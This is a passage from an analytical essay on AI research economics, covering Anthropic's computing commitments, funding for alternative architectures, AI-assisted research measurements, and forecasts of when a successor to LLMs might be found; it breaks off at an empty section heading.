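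Some of the growth in computing costs came from customer demand rather than research. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2 billion of charges for a donation programme. Anthropic needed the extra computing because customer demand exceeded its capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

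### Why the commitment totals disagree

Press reports put Anthropic's future computing commitments at anywhere from $417 billion to $895 billion. The figures differ mostly because the reports counted different contracts.

*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), a September Reuters report carried by CNA, draws on a confidential draft of the prospectus. The amounts it gives for six partners (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD) add up to $518 billion. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The Wall Street Journal's figure of around $450 billion, also from a draft, covered only cloud computing agreements.

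Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives $417 billion for agreements made since the end of 2025. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) dates the same sum to December 31, 2025, which can't be right, because Anthropic then had only about $55 billion of minimum purchase commitments and about $50 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Adding the $125–150 billion Anthropic expects to pay for more Google-designed chips gives another published total, $542–567 billion.

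Tom's Hardware instead added up every deal named in the October filing and got $782–807 billion. MarketWatch also put the total at up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating that number as a fixed liability, since it mixes firm commitments with potential spending.

Anthropic left its own total blank in October and filled it in on November 2, giving $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, substantially all for computing and infrastructure. This excludes the expected $125–150 billion for Google-designed chips and an AMD agreement worth more than $20 billion, because neither has a fixed dollar commitment. Removing those two from the Tom's Hardware list and raising Google's share to the newer figure of $121.3 billion brings the list to about $644 billion, so about $250 billion must come from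 deals the list didn't cover. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that much of the $895.4 billion relates to Anthropic Direct, the company's own dedicated infrastructure, which probably explains much of the gap.

None of these totals is a research budget. Anthropic can decide later how much of the capacity goes to customers and how much to research. It has to pay about $70 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $447 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). That is more than the first year's payments but less than a tenth of the total.

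### Money for companies that want a different design

Spending on other designs is easiest to see at companies that researchers founded to pursue them. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024 and reportedly another $2 billion in 2025. It has disclosed almost nothing about its method. LeCun's AMI Labs announced about $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models. A month later, Ineffable Intelligence announced $1.1 billion. Its founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. He wants a system that learns from its own experience instead of from human data.

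World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, builds models of three-dimensional space and had raised a little over $1.2 billion by February 2026. Sara Hooker, formerly head of research at the LLM developer Cohere, co-founded Adaption Labs to make systems that keep adapting after training. It raised $50 million.

Together, the five companies had raised about $6.4 billion by spring 2026. Some of that money may not fund a successor to LLMs, because Safe Superintelligence's undisclosed method could be a refinement of them, and World Labs, which models three-dimensional space, may borrow heavily from existing architectures. There were also few results to judge. World Labs had released Marble, which generates 3D scenes from text or pictures and is useful, but it isn't evidence of general intelligence. Investors in the other four companies relied mostly on the founders' records.

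OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 alone probably cost more than the five companies had raised, and those five will have to make their money last for several years. Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the gap is smaller than it looks, because the large companies spend so much on serving customers and aim so much of their research at product features. OpenAI's reported 2025 accounts support the point about customers. The point about product features is plausible, but it depends on how the companies split their research spending, which they don't publish, and Sutskever has an obvious interest in persuading people that $3 billion is enough.

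He also pointed out that the original transformer experiments used no more than 64 of the chips available at the time. If the next design is equally cheap to discover, a small share of a large budget could be enough, and so could a start-up's whole budget. Proving that it beats LLMs at full scale would cost far more.

Public grants are smaller still, at least where figures can be compared. In July 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced $100 million for a group of AI research institutes, some of which apply AI to subjects such as materials science and mental health. That is less than the lowest figure above for GPT-4.5's final run. But the $100 million is for only one programme, and it leaves out the salaries of academics who work on new designs without a large grant.

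| Quantity | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing costs, January–September 2026 | $18.8 billion | Known, but unaudited |
| Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases | $895.4 billion, running to 2045 | Known |
| World AI capital expenditure, 2026 | Approaching $1 trillion a year | Estimated |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2024 | About $5 billion, some 10% of it for final runs | Estimated |
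| Anthropic's training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | Estimated |
| Money raised by five companies pursuing other approaches | About $6.4 billion by spring 2026 | Partly announced, partly reported |
| Share of the large laboratories' R&D spent on successor designs | No published figure | Unknown |

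## How could spending on today's designs speed up the discovery of the next one?

Money meant for LLMs can help the search for other designs. It buys computers that can run other kinds of network, trains people who may later switch to other designs, and pays for software that anyone can reuse. It also brings in revenue and produces AI systems that can do some of the research. How much all this would help a successor depends partly on how closely the successor resembles an LLM.

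### Computers, people and software

AI chips mostly multiply and add large blocks of numbers, which nearly every kind of neural network needs, so engineers could use a data centre built for transformers to train a different design. Scott Alexander relies on this in Astral Codex Ten. He attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up. Companies have since scaled up, so he thinks a laboratory that bet on a new design in 2030 could quickly get enough computing power to train a version the size of a human brain.

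Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, expects that LLMs will never reach AGI but agrees about the head start. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he notes that LLMs went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though developers had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts along the way. Developers of the next design will already have both. The head start would be smaller if the successor suited different hardware. A network with sparse, irregular connections, like those in a brain, might run inefficiently on chips designed for dense, regular arithmetic.

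People can move too, as Sutskever, LeCun and Hooker did when they left senior posts at LLM developers to try something else. The boom probably helps explain why investors would give Sutskever or LeCun a billion dollars, but neither learned his skills from it, since both were leading researchers before anyone had trained an LLM. It may matter more for younger engineers, who now learn on the job how to train very large networks. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) found estimates, all from before ChatGPT, that the number of AI researchers was growing by 3% to 21% a year. He preferred 11.4%, the average growth in peer-reviewed papers over two decades.

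Software improvements carry over unevenly to new designs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early LLM, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A better method of adjusting parameters should work for many kinds of network, but a way for a transformer to compare words with less computation would be useless to a design that doesn't compare words.

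Data may carry over least to the next design. LLMs get most of their ability from imitating human text, but Byrnes expects a brain-like system to learn more like AlphaZero, which mastered Go from scratch by playing against itself. Such a system would have little use for cleaned-up text. A reply to Byrnes's essay disputes this, arguing that developers can combine imitation with trial and error in nearly any design, and would do so to get results sooner.

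### Revenue

A new design will probably lose money at first. Byrnes expects it to have trouble attracting attention and income until it can do things that LLMs can't, and LLMs can already do a lot. A company with a successful product can cover those losses without having to persuade investors again every year. Anthropic took in roughly seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a loop in which better AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more computing and data.

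A company doesn't have to spend its revenue on other designs, though. Anthropic's operating expenses also still slightly exceeded its revenue over those nine months, so for now its research depends on investors as well as customers.

### AI systems that do AI research

The most detailed measurements of AI systems helping to build their successors come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with the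 company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program run three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

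A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers worked on the problem for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

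Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had chosen badly. The rise from 51% is more informative, provided that Claude judges suggestions from Claude models fairly.

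These results are strongest where somebody has already chosen the goal and how to score it. An early version of a successor design would probably score worse than a polished LLM, so an agent told to raise the score would abandon it. Anthropic itself says that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, that most progress in between is incremental, and that it is unclear whether current methods can give a model the judgement to choose which problems matter.

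Results also depend on how much easy progress remains. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, contributors had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and two of the most active told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The AI models started from the contest's March 2026 record with a budget of up to $10,000 and made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help with an apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. That would explain why Claude could speed up Anthropic's starting code 52-fold while other agents barely improved a program that people had long been refining.

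### Does the help feed itself?

An AI system that speeds up research helps to produce a better system, which may speed up research again. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make progress accelerate by itself, without any growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing. They measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Existing algorithms affect the discovery of new ones directly, by making further discoveries easier or harder. They also do so indirectly, by making AI systems more capable and so more useful as researchers. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

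direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on discovery) > 1

Suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by 0.3% directly and raises capabilities by 0.5%, and that a 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%. The improvement in algorithms then raises the rate of discovery by a total of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.7%. With these invented figures, growth would gradually slow unless companies kept adding people and chips.

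Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, they roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they see evidence that it has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call this calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

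The help can be large even if it falls short of 15%. If each point on the index made research 9% more productive, a ten-point rise would make it about 2.4 times as productive (1.09¹⁰). That growth would depend on continued investment, which believers in the indirect claim already expect.

The larger doubt is whether the research that becomes more productive would include the search for a different design. In the model, algorithmic progress means reaching the same capabilities with less computing. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems become extremely good at some kinds of optimisation but not at other improvements, which would then limit overall progress. Finding a different design could easily be one of those other improvements. Experiments could also slow the search, since even a better researcher has to wait for a training run to finish.

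### Why Alexander expects a short wait

In his May 2026 essay, Alexander disputes the common inference that AGI is too far off to worry about because LLMs can't become AGI. He grants the premise for the sake of argument and asks how different the new design would have to be. He says AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun also expects AGI to come from deep learning, and Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander therefore concludes that the missing discovery should be about as big as the transformer or, at worst, as deep learning itself.

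He then estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects about nine more years before something equally important, and sixteen before a discovery on the scale of deep learning. These are median estimates. By the same rule, there is a 25% chance that the wait is at most three years in the first case or five in the second, which is about when many people who trust LLMs expect AGI to arrive.

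Alexander says that, in the past, new designs let scaling continue after an older design stopped improving with scale. He argues that the leading laboratories won't risk anything else while LLMs still improve this way. If scaling stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they tried the proposals they already had, after which progress would continue at about its old rate.

A few months would allow roughly one full-scale attempt at each of several proposals, run in parallel, since GPT-4.5's final training run alone probably took three to five months. The laboratories would also have to agree quickly that scaling had stopped working, even though a single model might be disappointing for other reasons. Most importantly, one of the existing proposals would have to be right. If none is, the laboratories would have to wait for a new discovery, for which Alexander's own middle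 estimate is nine years.

The argument also holds only if someone is producing those proposals now. If the leading laboratories won't risk other designs while LLMs keep improving, the ideas have to come from small teams inside those laboratories, from universities, or from companies such as LeCun's. The budgets of these groups would then affect the length of the delay much more than the budget for the next LLM.

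### Where the nine years come from

A simple formula reproduces Alexander's figures. Suppose t years have passed since the last breakthrough and X years remain until the next. If we have no reason to think we are early or late in that gap, the fraction already over, t/(t + X), is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The breakthrough arrives within x years if that fraction is at least t/(t + x). The chance of that is 1 − t/(t + x), which simplifies to

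chance of a breakthrough within x years = x / (t + x)

For t = 9, the chance is 3/12, or 25%, at three years; 9/18, or 50%, at nine years; and 27/36, or 75%, at 27 years. For deep learning, with t = 16, the chance reaches 25% after five years and four months.

The answer depends heavily on which breakthrough you count from. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the reasoning models of 2024. Counting from those gives t = 2 and an even chance of another advance within two years, but an advance of that size might not be enough to reach AGI. Even one on the scale of the transformer might not be enough. If AGI needs both a new way of learning continually and a new kind of world model, the formula gives only the wait for whichever comes first.

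The assumption that we are at a random point in the gap is also doubtful. People ask about the next design most often when they suspect the present one is failing, which may well be late in the gap. The gap might already be over. Few people in 2018 would have listed the transformer among the most important discoveries since the 1950s, and the next such discovery could be in a paper that hardly anyone has read.

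Alexander's own list shows how wide the range of outcomes is. After the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, the next entry is deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the formula in 1976, when t was also 9, would have expected an even chance of a breakthrough by 1985, but the wait was 34 years. The formula gives a 21% chance of waiting at least that long, so the example doesn't refute it, but a forecast that allows for both a three-year wait and a 34-year one isn't very useful.

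Calendar time also leaves out spending, which is what the indirect claim is about. The formula gives the same nine years whether companies spend a trillion dollars a year on AI or nothing.

### Counting effort instead of years

Tom Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy shows how to include effort in the estimate. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It treats each year since 1956, when the field of AI began, as one attempt to build AGI. After N failures, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(N + 2). The 64 failures by the end of 2020 give a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the sixteen years to 2036. This is almost the same method as Alexander's, since x/(t + x) with t = 65 and x = 16 also gives about 20%.

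Davidson rejects that result because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. He replaces the 50% with a starting probability of 1 in 300, based loosely on how long other ambitious technologies took, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 4%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the choice of comparable technologies greatly affects the conclusions.

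He then counts research effort instead of years. Measuring effort by researchers' time raises the estimate from 4% to 8%, and measuring it by the computing used for the largest AI systems raises it to 15%, because both were growing quickly. His overall estimate is about 8%, though plausible assumptions give anything from 1% to 18%. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems had become, so the estimate is a starting point that later evidence should change.

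The same step works for the wait since the transformer. If every year of a researcher's work has the same chance of producing the next breakthrough, the formula becomes new effort divided by total effort, past and new. The chance of a breakthrough reaches 50% when the new work equals the work already done since 2017.

Suppose effort was one unit a year in 2017 and has grown by 30% a year since. That rate is an illustration, and it is higher than any of Davidson's estimates. Effort would now be about 10.6 units a year (1.3⁹), and the total since 2017 would be about 36.6 units. If effort kept growing at the same rate, researchers would do another 36.6 units of work in about 2.5 years. That becomes the 50% point, down from nine years.

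| Growth in effort since 2017 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 9 years |
| 3% a year (Davidson's lowest estimate) | 2.5 years | 7.1 years |
| 11.4% a year (his preferred estimate) | 1.7 years | 4.5 years |
| 21% a year (his highest estimate) | 1.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 30% a year (illustration) | 1 year | 2.5 years |

All these figures assume that work on LLMs counts fully towards finding their successor. Suppose instead that only exploratory work counts, and that it has stayed at one unit a year since 2017. Researchers have then done nine units and need nine more years to do another nine, so the 50% point returns to nine years, however much spending on LLMs has grown.

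The truth probably lies in between, and even a small amount of spillover matters a great deal. If there had been one unit of exploratory work for every four units of ordinary work in 2017, and ordinary work had since grown by 30% a year while exploratory work stayed flat, the exploratory share would have fallen from 20% to about 2%. In this example, the 50% point is nine years away if ordinary work contributes nothing to the search. If the computers, people and tools left behind by each unit of ordinary work are worth a twentieth of a unit of exploratory work, the 50% point falls to 3.6 years, because there is now so much ordinary work that a twentieth of it exceeds all the deliberate exploration. Nobody has measured the actual fraction, and most of the disagreement about the indirect claim is over how large it is.

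### If ideas get harder to find

The discussion so far has assumed that each year of research has the same chance of success, but researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues studied this across several industries, and Cunningham and colleagues cite their finding that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Davidson cites the same work for the United States as a whole, where the effective number of researchers grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, or about 34-fold in total, while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

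Davidson builds this into his model. He considered counting every researcher-year as one attempt, as the table above does, but he prefers to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years so far as one attempt. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 then counts as much as going from 10,000 to 10,100.

That choice removes the whole gain from steady growth. If the total has grown by 30% a year since 2017 and continues to, researchers make about 26 attempts every year. Matching the attempts of the last nine years then takes another nine, so the 50% point is again nine years away. The wait becomes shorter only if growth speeds up. Growth of 60% a year from now on would reduce it to about five years.

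Alexander anticipates the objection and replies that fields usually gain researchers as their problems get harder. The two effects roughly cancel, so breakthroughs keep arriving at about the same intervals. This agrees with Davidson's method, in which steady growth leaves the wait unchanged. Alexander adds that AI has gained researchers unusually fast and will gain more once AI systems do research themselves, so he treats nine years as an upper bound. Davidson's figures support the point about researchers, since the 11.4% growth for AI is well above the 4.3% for American research in general. But faster growth helps only if it adds researchers who might find a new design. If AI agents mainly make the easier discoveries, the difficult ones could remain about as far away as before.

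### If the successor is small and cheap

Byrnes gives a different reason to doubt that the money matters. He thinks human intelligence has a fairly simple method at its core and that LLMs lack it. His evidence is that the brain's basic design has to fit in a small genome and changed little between chimpanzees and people, yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and computers without further redesign. Scientists still don't know how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, does this.

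Once somebody finds the method, Byrnes expects it to need very little computing, perhaps a single gaming graphics card. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computing that leading LLMs needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this would be 2 × 10²². A chip that performs 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, the speed used earlier for the Chinese developers, would need about 22,500 hours and cost $45,000 at $2 an hour. He also thinks it would take at most about 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. A small group could afford all of that without the boom.

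The long reply to his essay argues that a weaker and less efficient version would come first. Well over a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that could automate big parts of AI research. In that case the LLM data centres would matter a great deal. A simple idea can also take a long time to develop. According to the reply, most of what makes a modern LLM work could be explained in about 30 pages, yet it took many years of research to get there. Go programs also took years to progress through the range of human ability.

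Byrnes's timetable suggests that investment could help more than his hardware estimate implies. The 30 person-years cover only the last stretch. He says most of the work comes earlier, before the design can do anything impressive, and he expects the next design to be five to 25 years away. If the search takes that long, it matters how many people can afford to spend their careers on it, even if their experiments are cheap. Investors who made money from LLMs, or who fear missing the next boom, could pay those people.

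He is less impressed by AI assistance. He says LLMs will probably help to find the next design, but only as other research tools do, such as PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks. That was easier to believe in 2025, before the announcement that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He had used the hypothesis in the same essay as an example of a problem that might have an elegant solution and still resist a million-dollar prize. A mathematical conjecture comes with an exact standard for success, which the search for a new design lacks. Even so, the proof suggests that LLMs can contribute to research in ways that PyTorch has not.

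Even if researchers discover the next design in a basement, today's spending could still have helped them. They might have learned their skills at an LLM company, or relied on an AI system that cost billions of dollars to develop.

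## Could spending on today's designs slow that discovery down?

François Chollet thinks it already has. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI "by quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years", for two reasons. First, OpenAI had stopped publishing the details of its best research, and other frontier labs had done the same. Second, it had started a rush into LLMs that "sucked the oxygen out of the room", because new money and people went to LLMs instead of other ideas.

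The figure is hard to take literally. He spoke about a year and a half after ChatGPT launched, so even if all work on other designs had stopped at the launch, only a year and a half would have been lost by then. Most of the setback would have had to come later. Even if the rush had halved the work on other designs throughout what Sutskever calls the age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, the loss would be two and a half years' work.

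Chollet doesn't appear to have repeated or withdrawn the estimate. Afifi-Sabet reprinted it in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, and added that no LLM had come close to the mark on Chollet's benchmark. That claim was out of date, because Astra had posted its ARC-AGI-3 scores a month earlier. Chollet's position seems to have softened. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of an interview he gave to the start-up investor Y Combinator in 2026, he thinks AGI could arrive as early as 2030 and LLMs are making real progress, though inefficiently. He still wants more money for neglected methods, and he gives his own laboratory's approach only a 10–15% chance of success.

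An automated summary can get details wrong, but if AGI arrives in 2030 and OpenAI delayed it by five to ten years, it would otherwise have arrived between 2020 and 2025. The early part of that range is before ChatGPT existed. Either the delay was much shorter than he said, or LLMs have helped more than he expected.

### What secrecy costs

Mike Knoop, who runs the ARC Prize with Chollet, argued on the same podcast that less publication slows discovery. He said that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and Google's Gemini paper gave no technical detail, whereas open sharing had produced the transformer. He saw secrecy as a bet that one laboratory, rather than the whole field, would make the next breakthrough. Chollet added that the big laboratories had tried his puzzles, done badly and not published the results, so other teams could waste months on the same failures.

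When companies stop publishing, the field probably loses some of its most useful papers. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found that AI papers with a company author received about 26 citations on average, against 14 for the rest. The ratio was still roughly two to one after they adjusted for topic and year. About 60% of the company papers also had an author from a university or similar institution. Nobody seems to have measured how much research slowed when companies stopped publishing.

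Chollet's complaints about LLMs and about secrecy are also in tension. He calls LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. If he is right, secrecy about how to build them withholds little that researchers working on other designs need. It delays a successor only if the laboratories are also hiding something a different design would need, such as a training method that suits many kinds of network or the results of an abandoned attempt at a new architecture. That is quite possible, but outsiders can't check.

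### Whether AI research became narrower

The complaint about money and people is easier to test. Klinger and colleagues picked out the AI papers among 1.84 million posted on arXiv, a public repository, up to August 2020, and used a statistical model to sort the words in their abstracts into several hundred topics. They measured diversity by how evenly the papers spread across topics, by how different the topics were from one another, and by a combination of the two. Evenness and the combined measure rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. The difference between topics mostly levelled off earlier.

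Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers in repeated random samples of 1,000 from each group. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations in eighteen versions of an analysis that adjusted for how much each published. Companies were narrower in fifteen versions, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including Stanford and MIT.

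Economists have a reason to expect this narrowing. A company that keeps developing a second-best technology pays the whole cost, but its competitors can use it too if the leading one fails. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers therefore concentrate on the dominant technology even when everyone would be better off with more variety.

The timing fits Chollet's account poorly, though. Diversity stopped growing five years before ChatGPT, and three years before the time when he recalls researchers still sharing everything openly. OpenAI can't have caused most of that, and the data end too early to show what effect it had later. Topics are also a rough guide to designs. Two transformers count as different topics if one reads X-rays and the other reads contracts, while two very different networks could count as the same topic because both translate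 French.

Yann LeCun's recent career shows crowding out on a small scale, and how a researcher can escape it. He complains of a "monoculture" in AI. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, began as a project inside Meta with Mark Zuckerberg's support, and that conditions there became less favourable as Meta tried to catch up with its competitors. LeCun left in late 2025 and had raised about a billion dollars by March. Nvidia, which earns its money from the LLM boom, was one of the investors, so the boom that pushed his project out of Meta also helped to fund it elsewhere. But LeCun has a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and an unknown researcher with an equally good idea would have found it much harder to do the same.

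### A smaller share of a larger field

Other designs can lose share and still gain resources. If a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 while the share working on other designs falls from 20% to 5%, the number working on them rises from 200 to 500. Klinger and colleagues concede that some of their measures are relative and may understate the range of ideas in a growing field.

Chollet said on the podcast that a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016. If that were literally true, one in a thousand of the researchers of 2024 would match the whole field of 2015 in number. The true growth was surely smaller. Davidson's highest estimate, 21% a year, gives roughly a fivefold increase over the period, so one researcher in five would have to work on other designs to match the earlier field. That estimate predates ChatGPT, so the real increase may be larger.

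Chollet says that progress was faster when the field was small, because people explored in more directions. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, tested a similar idea on 90 million papers in 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014. They argue that overloaded readers judge a new paper by how it relates to famous ones, and that when too many new ideas appear at once, none of them gathers attention. They compare this to a sandpile, where a single grain can start an avalanche across the whole pile if grains fall slowly, but grains that fall fast cause many small slides that interfere with one another.

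They call a paper disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the older work it built on. The table gives the shares they estimated for fields of different sizes and the number of papers each share implies.

| Papers a year in the field | Disruptive papers | Highly disruptive papers (top 5% of all papers studied) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49%, or 490 | 8.8%, or 88 |
| 10,000 | 27%, or 2,700 | 3.6%, or 360 |
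| 100,000 | 13%, or 13,000 | 0.6%, or 600 |

As a field grows, the share of its papers that are highly disruptive falls steeply, but their number still rises. A field that publishes a hundred times as many papers gets about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. The greater worry for AI is that researchers in a large field might overlook the right idea even after it is published. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changes a lot from one year to the next (a correlation of 0.25). With 100,000 papers a year, it changes much less (0.74).

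Chu and Evans say that they can't rule out other causes. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* discusses the main rival explanation, which is that a young field tries many avenues, settles on a fruitful one and then grows because of it. Defenders of LLMs would say this is what happened with the transformer. Chu and Evans found that a field's size had an effect beyond the passage of time, but a field could still be large because its canon is good.

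A blog post about *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) calls the study's result sadly plausible but makes an exception for breakthroughs that a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. This exception is consistent with the study, which found that the few papers that reached the top in the largest fields typically did so in under a year, compared with nine years in small ones. A successor to LLMs could spread that quickly if it beat them in a cheap test, but it would be much easier to miss if it outperformed them only after a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

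### When the chips don't fit

A design can also fail an inexpensive test because it runs badly on the available machines. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Sara Hooker wrote it at Google, years before she co-founded Adaption Labs.

Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters, which they had invented in the 1960s and reinvented twice. But ordinary processors handle instructions largely one after another, while a neural network needs huge numbers of multiplications at once. Most of the special computers built for AI suited programs based on logic. The solution was graphics chips, which were made for video games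 but happened to do the right kind of arithmetic. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Companies have since designed chips around the multiplications that today's networks use most, so a design that needs other operations may now be at a greater disadvantage. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their performance drops sharply on AI chips. When she wrote, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and chipmakers wanted a use that would last more than three years. They can't count on that with an unproven design, which may never be proven without a suitable chip.

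She admits that it is hard to know whether any particular idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, may just not be very good. Her history also offers a counterargument to her worry, since spending on video games, for quite different reasons, rescued neural networks. And the cost of developing a chip looks like less of an obstacle than it did. AMI Labs' first billion dollars would pay for a dozen chips at the top of her range, although prices have probably gone up.

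How much the argument matters therefore depends on what the successor looks like. LeCun's JEPA is a deep network and suits the chips that companies already have. Chollet prefers program search, which may suit those chips less well. In program search, a system tries many small programs until one fits the examples. The number of possible programs grows very quickly as they get longer, so he wants a neural network to suggest which ones to try. He said in 2024 that deep learning already provides that half of the system. If he is right about the design, some of the spending he considers misdirected has helped develop part of it.

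### What a maze can teach a funder

A new design also needs funders who will back it while its scores are still poor. Lehman and Stanley (2011) hypothesize in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that most ambitious objectives don't reveal the path to them. Their best-known evidence comes from a simulated robot in a maze.

A small neural network steered the robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the exit. A program generated many such networks, kept some, altered them slightly and tried again, up to 250,000 times in each run. Some runs kept the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit. Others kept those whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had finished, regardless of where the exit was. A third set of runs kept networks at random, as a check. The hard maze had dead ends that ran close to the exit, so a robot often had to move away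 from the exit before it could reach it.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit did no better than choosing at random. Benchmark scores may mislead AI funders in the same way. If LLMs are a dead end that comes very close to general intelligence, a funder who ranks every project by its scores will keep paying people to work on them.

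The bottom row of the table shows why the comparison with research is limited. With two walls missing, the robot could wander off into empty space, where every spot was new and none was useful, and rewarding novelty almost stopped working. Research has no outer walls either, since anyone can invent a network that nobody has tried because it is a bad idea. Each of the robot's attempts also took little computing, whereas no one can afford even a hundred full-scale training runs of a new design. And the researchers built the maze's dead ends themselves, while people disagree about whether LLMs are in one. The experiment is a good reason not to judge every project by its present scores, but it gives no basis for deciding what fraction of its budget a government or company should spend on other designs.

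### If investors lose their money

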